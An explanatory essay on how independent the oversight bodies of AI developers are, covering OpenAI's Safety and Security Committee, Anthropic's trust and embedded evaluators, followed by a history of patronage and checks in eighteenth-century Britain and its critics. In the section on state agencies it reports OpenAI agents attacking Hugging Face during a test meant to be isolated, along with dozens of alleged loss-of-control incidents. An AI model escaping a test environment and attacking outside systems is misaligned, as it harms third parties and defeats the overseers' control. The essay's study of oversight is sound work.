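# The independence of oversight bodies over AI developers

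## Approval, veto and audit powers over AI developers

Several companies that build advanced AI models have accepted oversight from people outside their management. At Anthropic a trust elects most of the directors, and at OpenAI a committee of a nonprofit's board can stop a model's release. Outside research groups examine models and safety measures, and state officials investigate the companies and sometimes sue them. All of these bodies are formally separate from management, but many depend on the company, its founders, its investors or a government for their seats, money, information or legal powers. It is therefore unclear how much they can constrain the companies.

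In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, completed a restructuring that left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the plan to proceed on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions. Under one of them, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards on a model, up to halting its release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow release.

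OpenAI's safety committee had four members when O'Brien (2025) profiled its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. The other three members sit on the company's board, but Kolter does not. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. If nobody else has joined or left, the committee now has five members who can stop a release, and three of them are company directors.

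OpenAI's *Our structure* argues that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoid "fragmented governance". There is also a legal argument for sharing directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, so a person who sits on both boards has the same priority on each. *OpenAI Report Card*, which counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors as shared, replies that these same people also seek higher valuations for the company. Their two roles conflict when a release is halted. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that the commitments could be a very big deal or just "words on paper", and that it was too early to know which.

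### Overseers, controllers and three kinds of power

An overseer is a person or body with the power to approve, stop or examine what an AI developer does. A controller is anyone who can appoint, remove, pay or inform the overseer, or change its powers, and an overseer can have several. OpenAI's SSC has at least two controllers, the Foundation and the company that the SSC oversees. The Foundation, a nonprofit, fills the committee's seats. The company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, as OpenAI explained when it gave the committee the power to delay releases. The company must also supply the Foundation with staff and resources.

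Approval power lets an overseer permit an action beforehand, veto power lets it stop the action, and audit power lets it examine the action and report on it. If an overseer stays silent, whether from fear, overwork or ignorance, an action that needs its approval is blocked, but an action it can only veto goes ahead. An auditor cannot stop an action alone and depends on someone else to read its findings and act on them.

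Public documents leave some doubt about what kind of power the SSC holds. The Delaware wording reads like a veto. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes an effective right of approval, but adds that OpenAI has never published how it interprets the scope of "safety and security". Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be" overseen by the SSC. If that wording is exact, the company itself gives routine approval, and the SSC has to know enough about the company's decisions to intervene.

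Formal independence is separation written into law, a charter or a contract, which anyone with the documents can check. The SSC gained some in 2024, when chief executive Sam Altman left it and it gained the power to delay launches rather than only make recommendations (Fortune, 2024). Independence in practice is an overseer's willingness and ability to decide against its controller's wishes when doing so has serious downsides. This is much harder to observe, because the two sides usually agree. *Not For Private Gain* quotes Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model, so the committee does use its power. But Kolter also testified that it had met no pushback, so the two requests are weak evidence of how it would behave if the company resisted.

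### Boards, share classes, trusts and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires the managers and employees. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in stock. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its own trust, it concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability in company law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

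However, a company can create a class of shares with special voting powers, so a shareholder's control need not match the size of its stake. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's equity when the restructuring closed, but its special rights let it appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time. Anthropic created a class called Class T, whose holder elects and removes a certain number of directors, and gave it to a trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it for particular people or for a stated purpose. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company.

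Both Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This legally allows directors to reject a profitable but dangerous course. But as Anthropic has said of itself, PBC status does not make directors any more accountable to the public. The public cannot vote out directors who neglect the public purpose. Anthropic gave this lack of accountability as its reason for adding a trust.

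### Who the overseers are

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has indirect power over decisions about models, because it elects and removes a majority of the directors who make them. A board committee with a veto, such as the SSC, can block a particular release. Outside evaluators are research groups that test a developer's models and safeguards and report what they find. Some now work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems and staff. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds the Oversight Board, whose rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down bind the company.

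State agencies can compel evidence and go to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026 and sued it in November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit came after about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, in July during a test that should have been isolated.

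### Five levers of dependence

A controller can work on an overseer through appointment and removal, pay and budget, information, publication, and the power to amend the overseer's mandate.

Anyone with the power to appoint and dismiss an oversight body's members can choose people who already agree with them and deter those members from dissenting later. Short terms have much the same effect, because a critical member can simply not be renewed. For this reason, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of Meta's Oversight Board, calls for fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. Companies can also have a say in who serves as an outside evaluator. Under the terms of the nonprofit lab Transluce's six weeks inside OpenAI, which Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each person it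 sends needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could use the same step to keep out an evaluator it finds inconvenient.

Money affects an oversight body's independence through its members' pay and its budget for staff. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and desks. Yoshino and Lemos want funding that a company cannot take back after a decision it dislikes. Too small a budget can weaken oversight as much as a threat to members' pay. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company.

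Overseers also need information, because they cannot object to something they have never heard of. California alleges in its complaint, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If the allegation is right, an overseer that relied on public disclosures would have known of about a third of them. OpenAI told CBS News that it had been transparent since the Hugging Face attack, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found. Evaluators inside the company face a narrower limit on information. If an employee approaches staff of the evaluator Apollo Research without the company's prior approval, the staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers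 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Control over publication affects auditors most, because they have no other way to bring about change. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, the SSC receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, so readers can at least discount the report accordingly. Apollo Research secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

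The last power is the power to rewrite an oversight body's mandate. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the LTBT and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's reason is that the trust is an experiment and may need repair. The required majority rises as the trust's powers grow. Even if stockholders never use this power, trustees may avoid decisions that would provoke its use. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, which would make a quiet rewrite harder but is a weaker safeguard than requiring consent.

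Strength in some of these levers does not make up for weakness in another, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer sets up a five-member panel to approve its releases. A university appoints the members for single six-year terms. An endowment that the developer cannot touch pays them and their staff, they may publish whatever they like, and only a court can alter their charter. Before one release, the developer's engineers run ten safety tests. The model fails one, and the engineers send the panel only the nine passes. The panel approves the release unanimously. Nobody pressured the members, and they would have refused had they seen the tenth result, but they had no way of knowing about it. To an outsider, the panel's record looks the same as if the model had been safe.

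### Independence from whom, and with what skill

An overseer that is free to object may still fail to notice problems. After the Hugging Face attack, two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These limitations don't suggest that the researchers were reluctant to criticise OpenAI.

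The two failings need different remedies. An overseer who cannot follow the evidence needs more staff, while one who is afraid to use it needs secure tenure. In practice the failings overlap, because a company that limits an investigator's time on site or a committee's staff weakens the overseer without influencing anyone's judgment.

An oversight body's independence from the developer is separate from its independence from government. Christiano, besides sitting on the SSC, is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in this government role he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his tie to OpenAI, but it still leaves a government adviser on a committee that can stop a private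 company's release. Governments have their own interests in such releases and can be customers. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed it. A state agency may be independent of the developer but depend on politicians for its budget and leaders, while a company's own trust may be independent of politicians but depend on the company.

### Why some dependence is useful

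An overseer with no ties to a developer would know very little about it. Transluce, by working inside OpenAI, gets at least one unreleased model, internal evaluations that outsiders have not generally seen, and raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Overseers also learn from employees, who "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio. Expertise also comes from working at developers. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and a rule that barred everyone with such a past would exclude many of the people best able to judge a safety case.

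Much of the criticism of OpenAI's embedded evaluators calls for them to be embedded more deeply in the company, and for the company to have less say over what they see. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, but Transluce itself says its terms fall short of that.

An overseer's independence depends a good deal on whether it has a right to access or needs the developer's permission. As chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive all the information its directors regularly get, because OpenAI gave that commitment to Delaware's attorney general. Transluce can ask for more access as its work goes on, but OpenAI decides each time whether to grant it.

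## How patronage weakens a check: the eighteenth-century argument

In eighteenth-century Britain the House of Commons could refuse the king money and prosecute his ministers. But many of its members held paid posts that those ministers could take away. For decades writers argued over whether such a House could still restrain the king and his ministers. Several protections that judges have today, and that some regulators have borrowed, came out of that argument.

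### The constitution its admirers described

A mixed government divides power among king, nobles and commons so that each checks the others. Britain was the standard example. The king ran the government and commanded the army. The nobles sat in the House of Lords, and a small minority of the population elected the House of Commons. All three had to agree to any new law.

The French jurist Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that anyone with power tends to extend it as far as possible, so only another power can stop it. In his account of England, each house of Parliament can reject what the other has resolved, and the king can veto what both have agreed. The veto lets him protect his position but not make law. The houses vote him money a year at a time, and Montesquieu warned that if they ever granted it permanently, the king would no longer need them.

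The English jurist Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), compared king, Lords and Commons to three mechanical forces. Each pulls in its own direction, and together they move the government along a line that none of them would have taken alone. This depends on each force pulling independently, and Blackstone wrote that the constitution would soon end if one of the three lost its independence or became subservient to another.

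Montesquieu knew that formally separating powers might not be enough. Venice had different bodies to make laws, carry them out and judge cases, but the same nobility filled all of them, so they were almost one power. Jeremy Bentham and James Mill later took this worry much further. Montesquieu was more guarded about England than his admirers were. He declined to say whether the English enjoyed the liberty he described, and said only that their laws established it.

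### How the Crown came to have so many jobs to give

Patronage is the use of offices, pay or other favours to gain the recipients' compliance. The Crown had always had some favours to give, but it gained many more after the Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Britain then fought a series of long wars and paid for them by borrowing. Paying the interest on the debt required permanent taxes and officials to collect them. The Crown appointed these officials and could dismiss them without giving a reason.

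By January 1765 the national debt had passed £145 million, according to Blackstone. He listed the people who now owed their living to the Crown: customs officers in every port, excise officers in every inland district, postmasters in every town, and others down to the commissioners of hackney coaches. Ministers could also give preference in government loans to rich people, whose support was often the most useful.

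Blackstone's account carries some weight because he admired the constitution and had no wish to show that it had failed. He thought that a century of reform had taken away many of the Crown's open legal powers, or prerogatives, but that the new offices and the standing army had amply made up for the loss. He blamed earlier reformers for not foreseeing this, but concluded only that the Crown had not become too weak to play its part.

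### A Parliament that keeps its forms

Viscount Bolingbroke, a former minister, had drawn a much darker conclusion thirty years before. He was the leading writer of the opposition to Sir Robert Walpole, the king's chief minister, who held his majority together partly by handing out offices. Bolingbroke's *Dissertation Upon Parties* (1733–34) argued that a king who wanted absolute power no longer had any reason to abolish Parliament. If he could control its votes, he would have the strength of all three branches. Bolingbroke thought Henry VIII had ruled as a tyrant with Parliament's help. He also thought two or three hundred bought members across the two Houses would do more damage than ten times as many thousand soldiers. The Commons had 558 members, so 280 votes were enough to carry a full House.

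Bolingbroke's evidence was mostly about money. Charles II had a revenue of about £1.2 million a year, which his opponents called a fund for corruption, even though he had to pay for a fleet, a small army and the rest of the government out of it. George II received at least £800,000 a year for the Crown's own expenses alone, and Parliament made up any shortfall. A minister who saved a little of this each year would have a large sum ready for the next general election. The new taxes gave the Crown influence over voters as well as members of Parliament. Under William III, Parliament passed seven Acts against undue influence on elections, and one of them, as Bolingbroke remembered it, stated that excise officers had used threats and promises to control votes.

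He thought patronage was more dangerous than royal prerogative because it was harder to see. Everyone could see when a king claimed a prerogative, and over the centuries Parliament had learned to pass laws against such claims, but nobody had developed comparable defences against the giving of jobs.

Walpole's supporters answered that influence helped government run smoothly, and that a Crown without it would be too weak. Bolingbroke replied that if the Crown really lacked power, Parliament should give it more, openly and by law. He also distinguished two kinds of dependence that his opponents confused. He had no objection to the branches depending on each other, as the constitution required, since none could legislate alone. But a member of Parliament who needed a minister's goodwill for his income was dependent in a way the constitution had never intended. Once this second kind of dependence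 became general, Bolingbroke wrote, the constitution would be a "dead letter", and keeping its forms would only leave the country worse off.

Bolingbroke wanted Walpole out of office, so he was not impartial. He showed that the Crown had the means to buy a majority, but he didn't count how many votes patronage had changed.

After Walpole's death, Edmund Burke, a member of the Commons, repeated the charge in *Thoughts on the Present Discontents* (1770), a pamphlet against the court of George III. He argued that the Crown had lost power as prerogative but regained it as influence, which turned the Crown's natural opponents into its instruments. He also noticed that the members most obedient to the court were the keenest to assert the authority of the House. Whoever controls a body's votes benefits from every power the body has, so a strong mandate is poor evidence of independence.

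Burke had also received patronage himself. In 1763 he accepted a pension of £300 a year for his work as a politician's private secretary. According to the introduction to an 1886 edition of the pamphlet, he gave it up two years later when he found that it was supposed to have bought his services as well as rewarded them.

### Why some dependence might be necessary

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that Bolingbroke and his allies had asked the wrong question. His essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) starts from a maxim of political writers, that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. Hume thought this assumption was false of most individuals but sound for assemblies. A member who serves his party can count on its approval, so shame no longer restrains him. And because the majority decides, a self-interested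 majority makes the whole assembly act selfishly. Hume concluded that a constitution is safe only if each body's own interest keeps it within bounds.

By that test Britain's constitution should have collapsed. Only the Commons could grant money, and the king could not govern without it, so the House could have demanded another of his powers in return for each grant. His veto would not have protected him, because by Hume's time the royal assent was little more than a formality. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse it, in 1708. The Lords could not hold out against the Commons without the Crown's support. Hume therefore had to explain why the Commons had not taken all the power for itself.

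Hume argued that the Crown's power to appoint people to offices kept the House of Commons from taking over the government. A takeover would have made the House more powerful, but many members would have lost posts they held or hoped for. Their votes, together with those of the honest and disinterested members, were enough to protect the old constitution. Hume wrote that people could call this influence corruption, but that "some degree and some kind of it" was necessary to preserve mixed government.

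He limited this defence to the offices and honours that the Crown could grant, and condemned private bribery. He thought the opposition should have asked how much dependence was safe, though he doubted that anyone could fix the amount. One person, the king or a minister, controlled the Crown's patronage, and the same offices would give far more influence to someone able and ambitious than to someone weak.

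Hume's essay suggests an answer to Bolingbroke's proposal that Parliament should grant the Crown any missing power by law. The king already had a legal veto, but it was useless to him while the Commons controlled the money. Hume's own argument, however, requires a form of dependence that would stop the Commons from seizing power without also stopping it from investigating ministers. Offices did not meet this requirement, because a minister who could call on office-holders' votes to defend the Crown's powers could also use them to block an inquiry into his own conduct.

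Later history partly supports him. As the Crown's patronage shrank in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the Commons came to decide who governed, and the monarch's own power faded. Organised parties and a larger electorate also contributed to this change. The result was not the disaster that a defender of mixed government might have feared.

### Whether the checks contradict one another

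Thomas Paine wanted the American colonies to leave the British constitution altogether. In *Common Sense* (1776), he made two arguments against its checks, one much better than the other.

The first argument is that the checks between king and Commons rest on contradictory assumptions, which Paine called "a mere absurdity". The Commons can refuse the king money, which assumes that the king needs watching and that the Commons are wiser than he is. But the king can reject the Commons' bills, which assumes that he is wiser than they are.

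A person can be a useful check on someone else without being wiser, as long as they have different interests or tend to make different errors. If two business partners agree that every cheque needs both signatures, the rule can prevent theft even if neither partner is more honest or intelligent than the other. Hume's version of the constitution works even with knaves, provided that their interests lead them to check one another.

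Paine's second argument is that the most powerful part of a government gets its way in the end if the other parts can slow it but not stop it. In Britain that part was the Crown, and Paine thought it self-evident that the Crown owed its whole importance to being "the giver of places and pensions". He argued that the king's will was as much the law in Britain as in France, except that in Britain it reached the people as an act of Parliament.

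This argument doesn't need the first one, and it is close to Bolingbroke's. It assumes that Parliament could delay the Crown but not stop it, which Paine asserted without evidence. Parliament sometimes did stop it. Walpole resigned in 1742 when he lost his majority in the Commons, and Lord North, George III's chief minister, resigned in 1782 when the House turned against him over the American war. Patronage gave members more to lose by opposing the government, but a bad enough war could still lead them to do so.

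Hume thought that the Commons would overpower the Crown if nothing restrained it, while Paine thought that the Crown already dominated the Commons. But both believed that the offices the Crown gave out decided the balance of power. Paine also complained that the constitution was so complicated that the nation could suffer for years without finding out which part was at fault, an objection Hume did not address.

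### When an overseer objects: an illustration

A simple calculation shows how threats and favours affect someone who has to decide whether to object. Suppose that an overseer puts a value *d* on doing its duty. Let *p* be the chance that objecting brings retaliation, and *L* the loss that retaliation would cause. The overseer objects only if

*d* > *p* × *L*.

An imaginary judge earns £1,000 a year and expects to serve for another ten years. The most the judge would give up to rule honestly against the king, *d*, is £1,500. The figures below are invented.

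| Arrangement | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Does the judge rule against the king? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The king can dismiss the judge at will | 50% | £10,000 | £5,000 | No |
| The judge's tenure is secure, but the king can halve the salary | 50% | £5,000 | £2,500 | No |
| Tenure is secure and the salary is fixed | 5% | £10,000 | £500 | Yes |
| Tenure and salary are both secure, but the judge hopes for a royal pension worth £4,000 | 50% | £4,000 | £2,000 | No |

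Secure tenure is not enough if the king can still cut the salary. Securing both brings the expected loss well below £1,500, because only a small risk of dismissal remains. In the last case the king only withholds a favour, but for a judge who was counting on it, that is still a loss. Withheld favours were the main difficulty with members of Parliament, many of whom had no salary to lose but hoped for a good deal from the king. Bolingbroke thought the spread of luxury made this worse, since a gentleman who felt poor beside his newly rich neighbours would want a post more.

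A long term of office can strengthen or weaken an official's independence, depending on how easy dismissal is. If the official is easy to dismiss, a longer term means more to lose. Suppose the king can dismiss the judge at will. With two years left, the loss is £2,000 and half of that is £1,000, so the judge rules honestly. With ten years left, the same judge gives way. A longer term protects an official who is hard to dismiss, because it delays or removes the need to seek reappointment.

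The Crown can win a majority in an assembly without overcoming every member's sense of duty. It can give its favours to the members who are easiest to win over and leave the most stubborn alone.

### Remedies that lasted and remedies that failed

In 1701 Parliament acted against both threats and favours in the *Act of Settlement*, which settled the succession on a Protestant line. The Act provided that judges would hold office during good behaviour, with fixed salaries, and that the two Houses together could ask for a judge's removal. It also barred anyone who held a paid office or a pension from the Crown from sitting in the Commons. Both provisions were to take effect only after William III and his successor, Anne, had died.

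The rule on judges lasted. The royal household credits the Act with establishing judicial independence, which is broadly right. At first, though, a judge's commission still lapsed when the monarch died, so a new king could quietly drop the judges he disliked. Parliament changed this at the start of George III's reign. Since 1701 no judge of the higher English courts has lost office at the request of the two Houses.

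The ban on office-holders never took effect, because Parliament repealed it during Anne's reign. Parliament instead barred the holders of certain offices, and required other members who accepted a post from the Crown to give up their seats and stand for election again. There was a reasonable case for the change, since a complete ban would have kept ministers out of the House, where members could question them. But the new rule did little to limit patronage, because re-election was often easy. Even in the 1760s Britain had only about 160,000 voters in a population of eight million, and great landowners controlled many of the seats.

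Pensions were harder still to police, because the Crown's income also paid for secret service money, which a minister could use to reward a member privately. Parliament had more success when it reduced what ministers had to offer. In 1782 it abolished a number of offices under a bill of Burke's, barred government contractors from the Commons and took the vote away from revenue officers. Abolishing posts was more effective than banning members from accepting them, because a minister might find a way around a ban.

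Bolingbroke's preferred remedy was frequent elections, which would leave ministers too little time to build a dependent majority before voters could replace it. Parliament had limited its term to three years in 1694, but the members whom this limit was meant to restrain had the power to change it. In 1716 a Parliament elected for three years extended its own term to seven, and Bolingbroke complained that within twenty years people had got used to the longer term.

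Reformers wanted short terms for members of Parliament and long ones for judges because voters decided whether members returned, while the king would decide whether to reappoint judges. Frequent elections make members consider the voters, but frequent reappointment would have made judges consider the king's wishes. The case for short parliaments therefore assumes that people can vote freely, and excise officers weakened that case when they threatened voters.

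The protections for judges did not reach all of the American colonies. The Declaration of Independence complains that the king had made colonial judges dependent on him for their tenure and pay. In 1788 James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, writing in defence of the proposed United States Constitution, turned the English remedies into general rules. Madison argued in *Federalist* 51 that the members of each branch of government should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for their pay. He also wanted to tie each official's ambition to the powers of the office, so that defending those powers would serve the official's own interest. In the illustration above, this adds a selfish motive to the value of *d*. Hume, by contrast, had expected members' private interests to restrain their own House.

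Madison made an exception for judges, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. He thought the work required unusual qualifications, and that permanent tenure would soon end judges' sense of dependence on those who appointed them. Permanent tenure probably does remove the fear of dismissal, but it doesn't stop a president from choosing judges who already share his views.

Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 79 that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Under the Constitution, Congress may raise a judge's salary but may not lower it while the judge is in office. Hamilton explained that raises had to be allowed because a salary that was generous at the start of a long career might be worth very little by the end. The president serves only four years at a time, and the Constitution forbids both raises and cuts during his term, so Congress cannot use his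 pay to punish or tempt him.

The American rules have held up better than the English ban on office-holders, but politicians have found ways around some of them. A member of Congress may not hold a federal office at the same time. A member also may not take an office whose pay has gone up during the term for which he was elected until that term ends. When President-elect William Howard Taft wanted Senator Philander Knox as secretary of state in 1909, Congress cut the salary back to its old level. A president can also still offer a post to a member who is willing to resign for it.

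Hamilton's reasoning implies a weakness in the protection of judges' pay, because Congress can't cut a salary but can decline to raise it while prices rise. Congress evaded the protection of tenure most directly, by abolishing courts. In 1801 it created sixteen new circuit judgeships, and the outgoing president, John Adams, filled them with his supporters. The following year a new majority abolished the courts. This left the judges with no courts to sit in, although they had tenure during good behaviour and nobody had accused them of misbehaving.

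## When separate bodies act as one: Bentham, James Mill and their critics

Bolingbroke and Madison worried about pressure that one part of a government puts on another. But mixed government can also fail when nobody has bribed or threatened anyone, because the separate bodies have little reason to check each other if they want the same thing. Jeremy Bentham prepared the ground for this objection in 1776, and his ally James Mill turned it into a general argument in 1820.

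The objection applies to only one of the reasons for mixing forms of government. Aristotle hoped that a mixture of monarchy, aristocracy and popular rule would calm conflicts within Greek cities by giving both the many and the wealthy few a part in politics, according to *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022). This purpose requires each group to have a share of power. Blackstone and Montesquieu also wanted the groups to restrain one another, and groups do that only if their aims differ.

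### Bentham's mock proof

Bentham's *A Fragment on Government* (1776) examines a few pages of Blackstone's *Commentaries* almost line by line. Blackstone had argued that monarchies are strong, aristocracies are wise, and democracies mean well. Since Britain combined the three forms of government in its king, Lords and Commons, he concluded that it combined their virtues as well.

Bentham rewrote Blackstone's account as a proof in the style of a geometry textbook. He let 1 stand for the king, 1,000 for the nobles and 1,000,000 for the people. In Blackstone's account, the king has strength but lacks wisdom and honesty, the nobles have only wisdom, and the people have only honesty. Bentham crossed out what each group lacked and added up the rest. The British government, being 1 + 1,000 + 1,000,000, was therefore all-powerful, all-wise and all-honest. He added that crossing out the virtues and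 adding up the defects would just as well prove it all-weak, all-foolish and all-knavish.

The qualities of a mixed body depend on how its members make decisions. Suppose a safety panel consists of an engineer who understands the risks but hates confrontation and a lawyer who enjoys confrontation but doesn't understand the risks. The panel is both informed and brave if the lawyer relies on the engineer's analysis and does the arguing, but it is neither if the engineer gives way whenever the lawyer sounds confident.

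Blackstone had a better argument, which the parody doesn't address. He said each branch could veto the others' proposals, so if one proposed something harmful, another would resist it. This argument depends on the branches being independent, as Blackstone said they were. Bentham doubted that they were, partly because of patronage and partly because the king and many of the lords influenced who won seats in the Commons.

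Bentham also mocked the idea that the two houses contained different kinds of people. On Blackstone's theory, a duke's son who took a seat in the Commons would become "the very model of an Athenian cobbler". Bentham accepted that the Lords had more opportunity to gain experience, but he attributed this to their terms of service rather than their nobility, since they sat for life and members of the Commons might leave within seven years.

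If the same families sit in both houses, a second veto adds much less protection than Blackstone supposed. Bentham did not argue, however, that the two houses would combine against the public. He even allowed that there might be good grounds for admiring the British constitution, though he said he had not yet settled what they were.

### Mill's argument from combination

James Mill, who disliked hereditary aristocracy, tried in his essay *Government* to derive the right form of government from a few assumptions about human nature. He wrote it for a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and it first appeared in 1820, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*.

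James Mill began with the reason for having a government. Most of the things people want require labour to produce, and a strong person will take them from a weaker one if nothing prevents it. People therefore give a few among them the power to protect everyone. But those few have the same desires as everyone else, so the community needs protection from them too.

Mill argued that a king or a small nobility would never have enough and leave everyone else in peace. He took the opposite possibility seriously, because if it were true the best government would be an absolute monarchy, with only one person to satisfy. He defined power as security that other people will do what one wants. Nobody is content with less of that security if more is available, and almost anyone's actions might turn out to matter, so he concluded that the desire for power has no limit. As evidence he cited the slaveholders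 of the West Indies, English gentlemen whom he considered favourable specimens of humanity. They had treated enslaved people with terrible cruelty, even though they were not wholly free of restraint.

Defenders of mixed government usually pointed to Britain, but Mill said they would have to prove that Britain had a mixed government, that it was unusually well governed, and that the mixture was the reason. He thought a mixture could not survive, because if king, nobles and people each want as much power as they can get, any two of them "by combining may swallow up the third".

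A mixture of only two powers would do no better. If one is stronger, it will take from the weaker until it has everything. Exact equality would be an extraordinary accident, and it would end as soon as a stupid king succeeded a clever one. Each side would also tend to overestimate its own strength and start a fight.

Mill thought the king and the nobles would combine against the people. In his view, both want to live at the people's expense. The people want nobody to have power for private advantage, so neither the king nor the nobles can gain by joining them.

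Later in the essay, the argument no longer depends on kings or nobles. In 1793 Robert Jenkinson, later Lord Liverpool and prime minister when Mill wrote, had defended the existing House of Commons as a balance of interests. He said that landowners and merchants would each pursue their own advantage, but that the army officers, naval officers and lawyers in the House had no common interest and would stop either of the larger groups from dominating.

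Mill called such groups clubs. If the clubs fight one another, none of them can exploit the public, but if they cooperate, they can take whatever they like from everyone outside. Jenkinson had assumed that they would fight, even though fighting was against their interest. Mill pointed out that the landowners of different counties had already learned to act together, and he saw no reason why several clubs could not do the same. They could disagree about many things, provided they agreed enough to protect their shared advantages. He called the result "a motley aristocracy", which would govern as badly as any other kind.

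A company could create a similar problem by choosing its overseers from different professions. A scientist, a lawyer and an investor may disagree about almost everything, but if all three gain from the company's growth, their disagreements give the public little protection against it growing too fast.

### A check with the right interest

Mill agreed with the common opinion that all good government depends on checks, but he wanted one reliable check instead of several rival powers. He thought the checking body must be strong enough to overcome everyone who might gain from misrule, even if they combine. It must also have the same interest as the community, or it will misuse its strength.

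A body strong enough to restrain the king and the nobles together is also strong enough to rob the public. Because the body needed that strength, Mill proposed to limit how long its members served. A representative who holds power briefly and then lives for decades under the laws he helped to make would lose more from bad laws than he could gain from them.

However, Mill also let voters re-elect the same person any number of times, because good representatives become better with experience. Someone who wins twenty elections in a row hardly returns to ordinary life. The prospect of losing the next election restrains that person, so the remedy depends heavily on the voters.

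Mill pointed out that if one man chooses the representatives, he will choose people who serve his purposes, and that a few hundred or a few thousand electors will do the same. Representation is then just a clumsy way of doing what those electors could have done without it.

Mill was far less careful in deciding who should vote. He left out women, arguing that their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs, and thought it would do little harm to leave out men under forty as well, since most older men had sons. William Thompson, a fellow utilitarian, objected in 1825 that this contradicted Mill's own premises, because if anyone with unchecked power will abuse it, husbands will too. Mill's eldest son, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, called the paragraph the worst his father ever wrote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

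Mill was willing to keep the king and the House of Lords. He argued that if they were useful, a properly elected Commons would have every reason to preserve them, and would have created them if they had not existed. He accepted that a government might need several bodies with different jobs, but he did not expect their rivalry to protect the public.

### Macaulay's reply

The most famous answer to James Mill is Thomas Babington Macaulay's article in the *Edinburgh Review* of March 1829, reprinted in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. Macaulay replied with a mock proof. Mill had written elsewhere that hardly anyone can bear the strong disapproval of other people, and that people disapprove of whatever hurts them. From these two claims, Macaulay deduced that no ruler will ever do anything to hurt the people.

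The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from Mill's premises about as well as Mill's own conclusions do. Macaulay argued that Mill had reasoned from only half of human nature. People want wealth and power, but they also want others to think well of them, and nobody can work out in advance which desire will be stronger. Hundreds of absolute princes had reigned in Europe in the previous two centuries. If Mill were right, they would all have kept their subjects at bare subsistence and in constant terror, but Macaulay doubted that this was fully true of even one.

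He also denied that power is a single quantity of which one side must always have more. France had the larger army and England the larger fleet, and neither could conquer the other. Within Britain, the king could dissolve Parliament and create new peers, while the Commons could drive out his ministers. Well-informed people in 1829 still disagreed about whether the Crown or Parliament had gained ground since the reign of Queen Anne, though the answer should have been obvious by then if the stronger side always took from the weaker.

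Mill's central claim was that two branches of government will take over the third. Macaulay replied in part that "in politics two is not always the double of one". If every law needs the consent of all three branches, two of them cannot legally take away the powers of the third, just as eleven jurors cannot reach a unanimous verdict without the twelfth. They would have to use force, which is a danger under any constitution.

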